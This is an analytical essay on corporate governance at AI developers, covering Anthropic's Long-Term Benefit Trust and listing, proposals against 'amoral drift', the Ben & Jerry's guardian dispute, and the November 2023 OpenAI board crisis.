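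AI companies also take on large spending commitments as they grow. By Mowshowitz's count, Anthropic had $131 billion on hand when it filed its prospectus and had committed to buy roughly $800 billion of computing power. Even after the listing and accompanying private sale raised nearly $120 billion, the commitments were more than three times its cash. Anthropic will have to pay the rest from future revenue or new funding. A board that holds back a major product may therefore be giving up income the company needs to pay for computing power it has already agreed to buy.

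A stock market listing may give employees less reason to oppose the board. Once they can sell their shares and buy something safer, they have less to lose from the board's next decision, and some may be rich enough not to care. So growth does not weaken the board in every respect. The case that boards lose power is strongest for a company whose commitments are growing faster than its income and whose staff still hold most of their shares.

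### Changing what people are paid for

If the trouble comes from paying people in future profits, a company could change the terms of their pay. Tallarita thought the best hope for private governance was to make safety profitable. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* considers several ways to do this.

One proposal is to give employees performance share units, which are promises of shares whose number depends on results, usually over three years. The company would hand out more shares if it met its safety goals and fewer if it had accidents. Whoever measured safety would have great influence over everyone's pay. Because the board might itself drift from those safety goals, the chapter suggests using an outside referee like Anthropic's trust. Three years is also too short for some harms to appear. Copyright violations or biased outputs may come to light in that time, but research done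 today could contribute to a disaster decades from now, and few engineers would accept shares they could not collect until then.

A company could instead borrow money on unusual terms and pay its staff and suppliers in cash. With a corporate social responsibility bond, it repays the lenders only if it fails to meet its social goals. "Flexible low yield paper" is low-interest debt that turns into shares if the founders abandon the mission, which dilutes everyone else's stake. Either would make it expensive for people to push the company away from its mission.

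However, the penalty for drifting has to grow with the reward. A $1 billion bond gives shareholders good reason to refuse a reckless launch worth $500 million to them, but little reason to refuse one worth $20 billion. As the company grows, it needs to find more lenders who hope not to be repaid. According to the chapter, there may not be enough of them, since startups raise money from wealthy individuals and institutions, few of which invest on those terms. OpenAI said that donations and capped profits could not fund its research.

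### Companies with different legal forms

Comparing companies with different legal structures could show whether structure makes any difference. Maroussia Lévesque, a law professor at Queen's University, compared three such companies, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI, in a November 2026 report for the AI Now Institute, which researches AI and the public interest. OpenAI can also be compared with itself over time, because it began as a nonprofit, added a commercial arm with capped profits and then turned that arm into a PBC.

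All three companies claim to develop AI for the benefit of humanity. Lévesque compares their legal structures with their conduct and finds that, whatever the structure, they favour money when it conflicts with their mission. She attributes this to the cost of training and running AI systems, which forces companies to keep raising funds.

In *Coming Soon*, her advance summary of the report, Lévesque adds that stock market listings increase the financial pressure and will further weaken the incentive to put the mission first. She also sees some benefit, because securities law requires listed companies to disclose more and their shareholders can campaign for change. At Anthropic, disclosure is likely to matter more than campaigning, since public investors cannot win a general vote unless the founders are divided.

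### Why supporters of this view want public rules

In a May 2024 article for *The Economist*, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, two of the directors who voted to dismiss Altman, concluded from their experience that self-governance cannot reliably withstand the pressure of profit and that governments need to regulate AI companies. Tallarita had reached much the same view five months earlier. He thought that good corporate governance could help for a while, but that by the time an AI system became uncontrollable, it would be too late for a cautious board to "pull the plug". The *Harvard Law Review* chapter likewise ends by advising citizens who believe AI is dangerous not to leave the problem to private arrangements.

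The argument's conclusion depends more on its claims about bargaining than on its claims about law. Engineers can threaten to leave a careful company because a less careful one will hire them, and investors can likewise move their money. A rule that binds every developer gives engineers and investors fewer alternatives. A board that obeys such a rule also doesn't have to persuade anyone that caution is worth the money.

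Fan and Nguyen (2025), in *Novel Corporate Governance Structures*, propose amending corporate law to require every AI startup to have a board committee on safety. They examined OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, whose structures differ from the usual startup arrangement, in which venture capital firms take board seats and often hold most of the votes. They regard the new structures as full of conflicts of interest, and ask whether companies that build public aims into their governance end up neglecting ordinary oversight.

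OpenAI already has such a committee, with written authority to halt a release. Stokel-Walker explains that under the company's safety framework, an internal group assesses the risks of a new model, but Altman or someone he designates decides whether it is safe enough to release. To stop a launch, the committee would have to overrule him, and it would face the same pressure from employees and investors as any other board. Fan and Nguyen's rule would require every company it covers to have such a committee, but it would help the committee prevail only if it also gave members outside support, such as a regulator they could call on.

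Tallarita returned to the subject after Anthropic filed its prospectus, in the *Lawfare* podcast *Anthropic’s Safety Mission vs. Public-Company Pressure, November 10* (Frazier, 2026). He and Frazier discussed the company's trustees, its classes of stock and what would make a commitment to safety last when it conflicts sharply with profit. Anthropic's founders can now ignore a takeover bid or an angry shareholder, so the listing will test whether protection from shareholders is enough to preserve that commitment.

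### Weak points in the case

The evidence comes from very few companies, and the studies are not independent of one another because they all include OpenAI. Tallarita's lessons come from OpenAI alone, and the superstakeholder argument depends heavily on the crisis there. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were also raising enormous sums in the same few years, when investors were eager and AI researchers scarce. Their boards might be better able to constrain them in a calmer market.

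Google DeepMind complicates Lévesque's explanation. Alphabet can fund much of its AI work from the profits of its other businesses, so it depends less on outside money than OpenAI or Anthropic does. If it still behaves as they do, the need to raise funds cannot be the whole cause. Competition might explain all three cases, or Alphabet might be doing what its controlling founders want. Finding the same conduct at all three companies would cast doubt on the importance of legal form, but also on the importance of other differences between them.

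The chapter predicted that OpenAI would keep drifting towards profit. The company had announced a plan to turn its commercial arm into a public benefit corporation and give the nonprofit a "significant" stake. According to the Future of Life Institute (2026), which rates AI companies on safety, the chairman of the OpenAI nonprofit's board announced in May 2025, after outside pressure, that the nonprofit would keep control after all. It kept its power to appoint and remove directors in the October 2025 restructuring. OpenAI did move towards profit, since the cap on investors' returns was removed, but the nonprofit kept more control than the theory would suggest.

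Supporters of the theory can fairly reply that outside pressure saved the nonprofit's formal authority, which fits their view that boards need public help, and that nobody has yet seen the Foundation use that authority against the company's management. The settlement also may not be final. In June 2026, Fortune quoted one observer who would not be surprised if OpenAI asked the attorneys general to modify the agreement, should the structure prevent the company from getting a good price for its shares.

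A more serious difficulty is that a company can pursue profit without overruling its board, because the directors may agree with management. Even the November 2023 dismissal at OpenAI is an uncertain example of a board acting against profit. Stokel-Walker notes that an independent review attributed it to a breakdown in trust, not to concerns about safety. A former director has said the aim was to make OpenAI better able to achieve its mission. Both accounts could be true, but neither shows that the directors were trying to stop a particular profitable plan.

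Anthropic's prospectus raises the same problem. In Mowshowitz's reading, the company tells investors that it will not slow the development of advanced AI on its own, and that rivals will beat it unless it succeeds in using AI to improve AI. A board might approve such a statement because it fears its investors and staff, or because it sincerely believes a careful company does more good by staying ahead.

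Tallarita's remarks about who sits on boards suggest that directors quite likely agree with management. He wanted directors with more "cognitive distance", meaning people who see AI's risks differently from those who build it. He suspected that the board that dismissed Altman had too many AI experts to have enough distance, and that its successor, with more conventional business people, might also have too little. Directors who share management's outlook will rarely try to stop it, so their record will look much like that of directors who are afraid to try.

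## The case that mission control lasts, and the warning that it is too strong

Anthropic's trust was built on the idea that a mission guardian can keep its power as a company grows. The company and John Morley, David Berger and Amy Simmerman, the lawyers who helped design the trust, argue that it can. Jesse Fried and Idan Reiter of Harvard agree that a guardian's rights are real, but consider them dangerous. Fried discloses his own connection to the subject, having been an expert witness in a confidential arbitration connected to one of the disputes his paper discusses.

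### A different kind of stockholder

Customers, workers and suppliers can bargain with a company over their terms, but the general public has no contract with it to negotiate. Directors have little reason to make up for this, because stockholders elect them, can sue them and often arrange for part of their pay to be in shares. Anthropic therefore wanted stronger checks than corporate law provides.

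Anthropic's remedy was to make the trust a stockholder with different interests from the others. Directors chosen by the trustees have a reason to listen to them. The trustees own no shares in the company, and Anthropic says it pays them only for their time and service. The trust is legally a purpose trust, which Morley and colleagues explain is one that trustees manage for a stated purpose rather than for named beneficiaries. Its purpose matches the company's, so it includes the stockholders' financial interests.

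Anthropic expected the trust to intervene in rare, extreme situations, not in everyday business, where the company thinks safety and profit usually support each other. In an extreme situation, the trust could, for example, make sure that the company's leaders have reason to check a new model for catastrophic risks, or to secure it against foreign governments, before they try to be first to market.

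The trust's power was meant to grow with the company. It could at first elect one of five directors, then two, then three. According to Fried and Reiter, the second step was due in May 2026 or once the company had raised $5 billion, and the third in May 2027 or at $6 billion, whichever came first. In the theory of amoral drift, raising money gives investors more leverage over the board, but at Anthropic it also gave the trust more seats. Anthropic reasoned that a young company works best with few people to consult, while a mature one has larger effects on society and needs more checks.

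The rules for changing the trust follow the same reasoning. The trustees and the stockholders can agree on a change at any time. The trustees and the directors could also agree on one, but only until the trust gained the right to elect a majority of the board, because the trustees could then have rewritten the rules with directors they had chosen. The remaining route is the investor override, with its rising threshold.

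Morley and colleagues present the trustees' one-year terms as a way for trustees to re-evaluate each other often. Short terms also make it easy for trustees to drop a colleague who causes trouble. The trust will therefore resist management only if a majority of trustees want it to.

### The trust's record

Anthropic's fundraising gave the trust the right to appoint a majority of the board sooner. In February 2026 alone, the company raised $30 billion, five times the amount that triggered the last step. When Vas Narasimhan joined the board that April, Anthropic announced that directors appointed by the trust now held a majority.

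The trust's directors lost their majority when Jay Kreps resigned in May, and the board still had an empty seat in late October, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), a Chinese summary of a TechCrunch report. By then, the trust's directors had been a majority of the sitting board for two months at most.

Sources also disagree about who the four directors were. Fried and Reiter list Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, among the trust's choices as of April and say that common stockholders elected Chris Liddell. In October, loops lists Liddell as the trust's choice and Amodei as the stockholders'. If both lists were right when written, the trust's first majority depended on a senior manager's vote.

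The trustees have changed often too. Of the first five, only Neil "Buddy" Shah remains. An update to *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* records that Jason Matheny left in December 2023 to avoid conflicts with the policy work of RAND, the research organisation he ran, and that Paul Christiano left in April 2024 for a job at the US government's AI Safety Institute. By January 2026 the trust had three trustees for its five seats.

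One of those three was Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of California's Supreme Court. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*, reports that he left in August to become Anthropic's first chief global affairs officer. He had been a trustee for about seven months. A trustee with no shares to protect may still want to please management in the hope of a job, though the move does not show that Cuéllar was lenient. A mandatory gap between serving as a trustee and working for the company would weaken that incentive.

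Kahn writes that the trustees advise Anthropic's leaders on major decisions, especially those involving AI's risks and its effects on society. Such advice can matter a great deal and leave little public trace. For example, when Anthropic adopted its Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for handling dangerous models, in 2023, it said that any change would need the board's approval after consultation with the trust.

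In February 2026, Anthropic loosened its safety commitments. It had previously paused work on a model that it might class as dangerous. According to a *Wall Street Journal* report that Fried and Reiter cite, it said it would no longer pause such work if a competitor had released a comparable or better model. Fried and Reiter attribute the change to competition. The trustees may have agreed with it, or they may have objected and lost, since their directors were still a minority of the board.

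### Is the trust powerless?

The best-known criticism of the trust appeared on two internet forums whose members follow AI safety closely. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* observes that Anthropic offers the trust as a reason to believe the company will put safety ahead of profit, yet has not published the trust's terms. Stockholders can apparently overrule, change or abolish it. The essay concludes that Anthropic has not shown the trust could do anything stockholders dislike.

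How much this matters depends on the size of the supermajority. If 51% of the votes were enough, stockholders could remove the trust as easily as an ordinary board. At 95%, a few loyal holders could protect it from everyone else. Fried and Reiter cite a report from February 2026 that put each founder's stake at $7 billion when the company was worth $380 billion, which would have given the seven founders about 13% together. With a threshold of 85%, they would have needed just over two more percentage points to block an override. The trust might have been quite safe from investors, provided the founders wanted to keep it.

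Defenders of the trust can point to the public certificate of incorporation. The version Fried and Reiter examined barred the company from changing the size of the board without the trust's consent, except to add seats, at least half of which the trust would fill. Because of that right, and because the October 2026 charter contains no override, "powerless" is too strong a word. But neither fact settles the argument, because the trust agreement, which probably contains the override, is unpublished.

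The charter also used to limit the trust's majority. Some board decisions needed the approval of either the investors' director or 61% of all directors, and four directors out of seven fell short at 57%. Because the list of those decisions was in a confidential agreement, Fried and Reiter could not rule out that it covered every major one. The charter no longer contained this rule by October 2026, loops found.

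According to 凤凰网, the listing brought a different limit by making one of the trust's four seats a "designated" seat. If the trust chooses someone for that seat, or removes that person without alleging misconduct, the board's nominating committee can refuse and send the decision to a vote of Anthropic's employees. The trust can therefore fill three seats alone, the founders have three, and employees may decide who holds the seventh. Many employees hold shares, so the theory of amoral drift gives a reason to worry about that vote.

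Anthropic's prospectus also covers what happens if the trust's stock passes to someone with no commitment to the mission. KSL reports that the directors would still have to follow the provisions on the company's public benefit purpose. That is a modest safeguard, because directors can easily satisfy a public benefit corporation's duties.

The trust has considerable formal authority, but its power in practice is much harder to judge. Fried and Reiter instead study a company whose guardians did use their rights against the owner.

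### Ben & Jerry's

Ben Cohen and Jerry Greenfield founded the ice cream company Ben & Jerry's in Vermont in 1978 and kept control after selling shares to the public in 1984. By 1999 the shares had fallen nearly 50% from their peak. Unilever, a consumer goods conglomerate, bought the company in 2000 and, to get the deal, accepted a board it could not control. Nine of the eleven seats went to independent directors who chose one another and their successors, and Unilever filled the other two.

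The contracts divided power by subject. Unilever appointed the chief executive and was in charge of finance and operations. The independent directors were primarily responsible for the company's social mission and for protecting its brand. They could stop the chief executive from licensing the trademark in a way they reasonably considered inconsistent with the brand, and they directed the company's charitable giving.

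For two decades the two sides kept their disputes private. The directors later said in a lawsuit that in 2008 the chief executive proposed closing a factory in Waterbury, Vermont. They said they objected because of the damage to the local economy, and that Unilever agreed to keep it open. If their account is right, the directors made the owner change a major operating decision, although Unilever was formally in charge of operations.

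The public conflict began in July 2021, when Ben & Jerry's told Avi Zinger, who made and sold its ice cream in Israel, that it would not renew his licence when it expired at the end of 2022. The directors, led by Anuradha Mittal, wanted to end sales in the Israeli-occupied West Bank. In Fried and Reiter's account, Israeli law barred Zinger from selling in Israel while refusing to sell in the settlements, so the company could leave the settlements only by leaving Israel too.

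The directors did not even control the announcement. Against their wishes, the chief executive added a sentence promising that Ben & Jerry's would stay in Israel "through a different arrangement." The directors then told NBC that the statement did not represent their position.

At least six American states ordered their pension funds to sell Unilever securities. New York's fund held $111 million of its stock. Unilever's share price fell by as much as 6% that month, cutting its market value by almost $10 billion. The activist investor Nelson Peltz, whose fund was buying Unilever shares, advised its chief executive, Alan Jope, to end the boycott. Peltz joined the board in July 2022, and Jope announced his retirement that September.

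Unilever had already undone the directors' decision. In June 2022 it settled a lawsuit with Zinger by giving him the rights to sell the ice cream in Israel and the West Bank indefinitely, under its Hebrew and Arabic names. The settlement made him the owner of the business, for which he had held only a temporary licence before the directors acted.

The directors sued, and in December 2022 Unilever agreed to a settlement that included $5 million for human rights and humanitarian groups. Under a later amendment, it also promised $2 million a year for at least ten years to a Palestinian almond collective or its farmers. The two sides returned to court in 2024 over how Unilever was carrying out the deal. In 2025, after a dispute over an audit, Unilever stopped funding the Ben & Jerry's Foundation, which had been receiving about $5 million a year.

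Unilever then moved its ice cream brands into a separate company, Magnum, which listed in December 2025. Magnum imposed a nine-year term limit that counted years already served, so Mittal and two other directors lost their seats. The remaining independent directors resigned rather than sign Magnum's code of conduct, which left only the owner's two appointees on the board. The former directors asked a court in early 2026 to let them challenge the changes.

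### Why guardians might do too much

Fried and Reiter generalize from this history. A company with guardians takes money from investors who want profit, then lets people those investors cannot replace decide how much profit to give up. The company can reward managers for a higher share price, but it cannot similarly reward guardians for benefiting humanity, because nobody can measure that benefit well enough to write it into a contract. Guardians therefore answer to nobody and have no financial incentive to pursue the mission sensibly.

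Fried and Reiter accept the usual worry that such people might give in to commercial pressure, but add that these guardians could also pick a costly fight and lose it. They call it "double trouble" when guardians harm investors and also bring about the opposite of what the guardians wanted. The chance of this is "Ben & Jerry's risk."

They know of only three companies that have combined profit-seeking investors with guardians whose mission sharply conflicts with profit: Ben & Jerry's, OpenAI and Anthropic. They leave out companies such as Novo Nordisk, whose controlling foundation wants profits to fund its causes. OpenAI is their second case of double trouble. Its directors dismissed Sam Altman in 2023, apparently in part over safety, but he returned. Some of the most safety-minded researchers eventually left to start competitors.

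Unilever published disappointing financial results around the time of the boycott announcement, as Fried and Reiter acknowledge, so nobody can attribute the whole $10 billion loss to the guardians. Jope's departure also had other causes. The paper's source for it is a Reuters report whose headline mentions a "GSK debacle" and an activist investor's arrival.

The bigger difficulty is that the Ben & Jerry's directors failed in their mission because they had too little power. They had the formal authority to object to how the company used its brand. But Unilever had the chief executive, the staff who ran the website and most of the money, and it could transfer the Israeli business while the directors were still protesting. Guardians who appointed the chief executive might have ended the sales, at an even higher cost to Unilever. The case is good evidence that guardians can hurt investors, but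 weaker evidence that giving them more power would hurt the mission.

It also casts some doubt on the phrase "fully insulated," which Fried and Reiter use for guardians whom investors cannot remove, because Magnum removed Mittal by changing the bylaws. Fried and Reiter reply that the legality of the change is disputed, and that everyone involved had treated the directors as irremovable for more than four years, by which time much of the damage to Unilever was done.

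### OpenAI after the restructuring

Fried and Reiter think OpenAI's 2025 restructuring did little to reduce the risk. It removed the cap on investors' profits but did not make the self-appointed guardians accountable to them. On safety and security matters, the company's directors must ignore stockholders' returns, and the attorneys general define those matters to include everything the Safety and Security Committee decides. Many AI projects raise some safety question, so the committee's veto could apply to much of the business.

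Investors did get one new right, which lets holders of two-thirds of the votes outside the OpenAI Foundation remove up to a third of the company's directors in any twelve months. Fried and Reiter doubt that it gives investors much power, since the Foundation can immediately choose the replacements. It would also be hard to use. By their figures, Microsoft owned 27% of the company, and the other investors and employees owned 47%. Two-thirds of that combined 74% is a little over 49%, so if votes follow ownership, the others could not remove anyone without Microsoft.

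Fried and Reiter still doubt that OpenAI's guardians will provoke another crisis soon. The directors have changed, and whoever chose the new ones presumably expected them to behave differently. Competitors have caught up, so slowing OpenAI down would benefit the public less. Engineers could take a cancelled project elsewhere, and lower profits would leave the Foundation less to give away. For the next few years, then, Fried and Reiter expect much the same as people who fear amoral drift.

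They expect the risk to rise in the long run, because nobody can know who the guardians will be or what those guardians will care about. The directors who took office at Ben & Jerry's in 2000 had served quietly on its previous board. Few people then would have guessed that their successors would fight the owner over Israel two decades later.

### For and against an investor override

Fried and Reiter prefer the investor override, which they call a "kill switch." If a large enough group of investors can remove the guardians, the guardians have a reason to avoid anything most investors would find outrageous, and the investors may never need to act. The override might even help the mission by discouraging guardians from starting fights they will lose. Fried and Reiter argue that investors would be unlikely to use it if humanity really were in danger, because many would support the guardians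 and the rest would fear public criticism or government intervention.

Hart and Zingales's work on shareholders with a conscience offers some support for this. Unlike a small shareholder who sells to a polluting bidder, one who votes on the bid gets the money only if it is approved, so his vote affects the profit and the pollution to the same degree. He may well vote against the bid. It is less clear that investment funds voting on behalf of savers would do the same, since they may believe they should consider only returns.

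But an override would be most likely to fail in the situations Anthropic says it created its trust for. Suppose a new model would add $50 billion to the company's value but carry a one-in-1,000 chance of a disaster that costs the public $100 trillion. The expected loss to the public is $100 billion, twice the gain to investors, so the directors refuse to release it. The release would have gone well in 999 cases out of 1,000, so investors would see a safe product and $50 billion forgone, and might sincerely believe that the guardians had lost their judgment.

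Harm to investors is a poor measure of whether guardians have failed, because a guardian who never costs investors anything is not constraining the company much when profit and safety conflict. Fried and Reiter write mainly about risks to investors, but they concede that an override makes guardians more likely to do too little. They also say they do not know whether society is better off with OpenAI's guardians fully insulated.

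The effect of an override would also depend on who owns the company. Unilever owned all of Ben & Jerry's, so any supermajority rule would have let it dismiss the independent directors whenever it liked, leaving them with little more than an advisory role. Guardians keep real power only if ownership is spread among people who disagree, or if someone sympathetic to the mission holds enough votes to block an override.

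Fried and Reiter published their paper in May 2026, before Anthropic's listing. If the founders and employees now hold the override, as Mowshowitz reads the prospectus, Fried and Reiter's argument no longer supports it. The override would not help a pension fund that thought the trust was wasting the fund's money.

Investors bought the shares anyway, and KSL reported that the company was expected to be worth $1.5 trillion. This suggests that a company can raise money without giving outside investors a clear way to remove its guardians. It is weaker evidence that the guardians are strong, since buyers may have paid so much because they did not expect the trust to cost them anything.

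Fried and Reiter also doubt that guardians at one or two companies can do the public much good while competitors are free to take up any projects those companies abandon. This objection applies with or without an override. It is weaker when a company is well ahead of its rivals, or when it has found a danger that they would also want to avoid once they knew of it.

### How to tell a strong trust from an unused one

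Anthropic has had no public fight like the one at Ben & Jerry's. Fried and Reiter list several possible reasons, including the company's youth, the people involved, the trust's limited powers and the deterrent effect of the override, but say they don't know which is right.

Outsiders can learn little about a board's power from the absence of conflict, as Ben & Jerry's shows. The dispute over the Waterbury factory was in 2008, but the directors' account of it appeared in a court filing in 2022. Someone studying the company in between could easily have thought the board only chose ice cream flavours, when it had saved a factory. They also could not have known that the board would lose when it tried something more expensive.

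Publishing Anthropic's trust agreement would show who can override the trustees and how many votes that takes, but not whether the trustees are willing to use their power. To judge that, outsiders would need evidence that the trust or its directors had stopped or changed a plan management had already committed to, with a date and a budget, even though doing so significantly hurt the company. The decision would also have to stand long enough for founders, staff and customers to push back.

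Anthropic could publish such cases after a delay, failures as well as successes, perhaps in its regular public benefit report to stockholders. A trust that objected ten times in two years and got its way in eight would look strong, even if it had never removed a director, while one that lost nine of the ten would look weak. If the trust had never objected, the report would at least show that its power was untested.

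A dispute over the designated seat could test the trust's power more publicly. Suppose the trust removes the director in that seat for siding with management over a dangerous release, and the nominating committee refuses to accept the removal. Employees would have to choose between the trust and the company's leaders, with the value of their shares at stake. If they backed the trust and the release stayed cancelled, it would be hard to call the trust powerless.

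## Whether dependence on leaders and staff defeats a board

When OpenAI's board fired its chief executive in November 2023, nearly all the employees backed him, with the value of their shares at stake, and the directors agreed to reinstate him within four days. This is the best evidence that key-person dependence, meaning the share of a company's value that would leave with its chief executive or core staff, can defeat a board with full formal authority. But the directors had also prepared badly and explained almost nothing, so a better organised board might have held out against the same staff and investors.

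### Five days in November 2023

OpenAI's nonprofit board then had six members. Three worked at the company: chief executive Sam Altman, president and board chairman Greg Brockman, and chief scientist Ilya Sutskever. The other three, who were independent and owned no shares, were Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer site Quora; technology entrepreneur Tasha McCauley; and Helen Toner of Georgetown University. Sutskever and the three independents voted to dismiss Altman, and they needed all four votes for a majority.

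The board announced the decision on Friday, November 17, in a statement published by OpenAI (2023). It accused Altman of being "not consistently candid" with it and said this had hindered its ability to do its job, but gave no example. The directors made Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, interim chief executive. They removed Brockman as chairman but expected him to stay at the company and report to her. They said they expected a "seamless transition".

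Brockman resigned the same day. Three more people followed him, including Jakub Pachocki, the director of research, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI coup* (2023). Microsoft had learned of the dismissal only shortly before the public did, but its first response was calm, saying that it "remains committed to Mira and their team" (O'Brien, 2023).

Over the weekend, investors and executives pressed the board to bring Altman back. According to The Mendocino Voice (2026), McCauley later testified that the directors heard reports of Altman and Brockman calling employees to say, "There's been an evil coup." In an October 2025 deposition, Sutskever said that OpenAI's executives warned the directors that the company would be destroyed without Altman, and that its destruction would be inconsistent with its mission. Sutskever, who disagreed with Toner, recalled her replying that it would be consistent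 with the mission.

The directors also discussed merging OpenAI with Anthropic, whose leaders would have run the combined company. Sutskever testified that he was very unhappy with the idea but that the other directors were much more open to it. He said the discussions ended almost immediately because Anthropic saw practical obstacles, and that he did not know which side had proposed the merger.

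By Sunday, November 19, Murati was trying to bring Altman back. The board replaced her with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video site Twitch. According to *The CEO Is O̶u̶t̶ In*, Shear then threatened to resign unless the directors gave him evidence of Altman's wrongdoing. Late that night Microsoft announced that it was hiring Altman and Brockman to run a new AI research group. McDonnell and Rozenshtein describe this as a plan to rebuild OpenAI inside Microsoft, and think many of OpenAI's best researchers would have joined.

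On Monday, employees published a letter telling the directors to reinstate Altman and resign. They wrote that they might otherwise leave for Microsoft, which had assured them it had jobs for everyone. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed, including Sutskever, who said publicly that he regretted his part in the board's actions.

Many of those employees were waiting to sell shares to Thrive Capital in a deal that closed in February. The price under discussion valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, and probably nobody would have paid that if Altman and most of the staff had left.

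The two sides reached an agreement late on Tuesday, November 21. Altman got his job back, but not yet his board seat. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board. D'Angelo stayed, and the software executive Bret Taylor and the former Treasury secretary Larry Summers joined him. Microsoft later obtained a non-voting seat, which it has since given up.

Taylor and Summers hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate, and OpenAI published a summary of the firm's findings in March 2024. WilmerHale concluded that the old board had acted within its authority and had removed Altman because of a breakdown in trust, but that his conduct did not require removal. It also found that the directors had acted on a short timetable and had not warned important partners, made a full inquiry or heard Altman's side. Altman rejoined the board when the summary came out.

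### What the directors feared

Several people involved testified in 2026 in Elon Musk's lawsuit over OpenAI's conversion to a for-profit company. Sutskever said he had spent about a year gathering evidence for the board of what he called Altman's "consistent pattern of lying" (Reuters, *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof*, 2026). Toner said that an approach from Sutskever was one starting point for the dismissal, and that the directors' phrase was "a pattern of behavior" (Fortune, 2026).

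In similar recorded testimony, Murati said Altman told one person one thing and another the opposite, and that he was "creating chaos", according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026). McCauley said the directors had real doubts about whether they could trust what Altman told them. She also doubted that the nonprofit board still exercised meaningful oversight of the commercial business, at a time when she expected the stakes for AI safety to rise.

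Altman gave a very different account. According to Quartz (2026), he called his dismissal an "incredible betrayal" that took him by surprise, and said the board had given him little justification.

McCauley's testimony helps reconcile the two usual explanations of the dismissal, that it was about trust and that it was about safety. The directors believed they could not oversee a company whose chief executive did not give them reliable information, and they expected oversight to matter more as the technology improved. Nobody described a particular product they were trying to stop. The directors seem to have thought they were losing control in the way Aghion and Tirole describe, because they lacked information, and they used the strongest power they had to regain it.

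The testimony against Altman has weaknesses. Most of the witnesses had fallen out with him, and the former directors had a reason to justify a decision that led to them losing their seats. Sutskever conceded in his deposition that he had relied on Murati for much of his evidence, and said he had since learned how important first-hand knowledge is.

### Weak leverage and poor preparation

The directors made several avoidable mistakes. Most or all of the screenshots in Sutskever's main 52-page memo to the independent directors came from Murati. He did not question the other executives it named as possible witnesses, and he knew of no discussion among the directors about interviewing them. He called the process rushed and blamed the board's inexperience. He had also expected employees not to feel strongly either way, and he was badly wrong.

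Choosing Murati as interim chief executive was another mistake. She had supplied evidence against Altman, so the directors had some reason to expect her support, but within two days she was trying to bring him back. They then had to find a second successor over a weekend, during a revolt, and the man they chose also wanted to see their evidence.

The directors' silence made all of this worse. Employees learned from the announcement that Altman had been less than candid, but not about what. Altman and Brockman had friends throughout the company and could describe events as they saw them, while the directors gave employees no competing account.

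Sutskever sent his memo by a form of disappearing email and kept it from Altman, because he thought that if Altman learned of the board's discussions, he would "find a way to make them disappear". A board that consults senior staff, tells its main investor and interviews a dozen witnesses might also alert the person it is investigating. OpenAI's directors had a majority of one, so they would have lost it if a single ally had changed sides. Secrecy protected the vote, but it also meant that almost nobody was ready to defend the decision.

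The directors might have gained time by preparing better, as Microsoft's initial statement of support for Murati suggests. They could have briefed Microsoft on the morning of Altman's firing, signed a contract with a successor beforehand, and sent every employee three pages of documented examples supporting their decision by Friday evening. Microsoft moved to hire Altman only two days later, after resignations and pressure from staff had shown that OpenAI might fall apart without him.

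But better explanations alone probably would not have saved the decision. Murati and Sutskever knew more of the evidence than almost anyone else, and both ended up supporting Altman's return. Sutskever had wanted Altman gone for at least a year and still thought badly of his conduct, but he supported the return because, according to Republic World, he feared that OpenAI would collapse without Altman.

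Money does not obviously explain Sutskever's change of mind. He testified that he was not worried at the time about losing his stake in OpenAI. The stake has since grown greatly, and he valued it at about $7 billion in May 2026, according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates* (2026). Other employees may have signed the letter because they admired Altman, feared for their jobs, wanted to sell their shares or did not want to be among the few who refused. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* stresses their financial interest, but one cannot tell from a letter with more than 700 names how much each motive mattered.

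The board probably lost so quickly because it was poorly prepared. The fact that staff were willing to leave together, and Microsoft was willing to hire them, better explains the defeat itself. With a successor ready, the directors might have kept Altman out for longer, but they would still have needed most of the engineers to stay.

### Why success strengthens a chief executive

The OpenAI crisis was unusually fast. A chief executive more often gains power over a board gradually, by influencing who joins it. *Endogenously Chosen Boards of Directors and Their Monitoring of the CEO* (Hermalin and Weisbach, 1998) models how this happens.

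In the model, directors estimate their chief executive's ability from the company's results and compare it with what they could expect from a successor. When a board seat becomes vacant, the chief executive and the directors bargain, openly or tacitly, over who will fill it. The chief executive wants someone friendly who will not monitor closely. The better the results have been, the more the directors stand to lose if the chief executive leaves, so the more they will concede. The board then monitors less, and the next vacancy may make it friendlier still.

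Consider a simplified example with invented numbers. Directors think there is a 60% chance that their chief executive is worth $10 billion more to the company than a successor, and a 40% chance that he is worth $10 billion less. On average he is worth $2 billion more, so without further information they would keep him. Through a thorough inquiry, they could find out which is true and replace him if he is worth less. That would save $10 billion in 40% of cases, so the inquiry is worth $4 billion.

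The company then launches a hugely successful product, and the directors raise their estimate from 60% to 90%. They now expect to lose $8 billion if he leaves, so he can ask for four times as much as before. They also have less reason to investigate, because the inquiry is much less likely to show that they should replace him and is therefore worth only $1 billion.

A board can sensibly avoid constantly checking on a leader who has repeatedly done the job well. But commercial results are evidence only of commercial ability, and a board that protects a mission has to judge more than that. The success of ChatGPT, which OpenAI launched in November 2022, gave the directors good reason to think that Altman could build a popular product. It also made him hard to replace, even though it didn't show whether he was being candid with them.

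OpenAI's board lost several directors in 2023 for various reasons and had not replaced them by November, so it did not simply grow friendlier after ChatGPT, as the model would suggest. Sutskever testified that he had been waiting for a time when most of the board was "not obviously friendly with Sam". Bargaining over seats continued, however. In October, Toner published an article that Sutskever remembered as praising Anthropic. Sutskever discussed with Altman whether she should leave the board, and at one point supported the idea. If she had left and a friend of Altman's had replaced her, there would not have been four votes against him a month later.

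Altman's return showed his bargaining power, since three of the four directors who had voted against him gave up their seats. In the model, a board changes in this way one vacancy at a time, but OpenAI's board changed within days.

Some broader evidence supports the model, though none of it concerns AI companies. In *Boards of Directors as an Endogenously Determined Institution*, Hermalin and Weisbach (2001) survey existing research and find that board membership appears to change with the chief executive's bargaining power. They also find that a board's composition is related to its decisions about replacing the chief executive, but not to the company's performance. Board membership can therefore matter a good deal for control even where it has no visible effect on performance.

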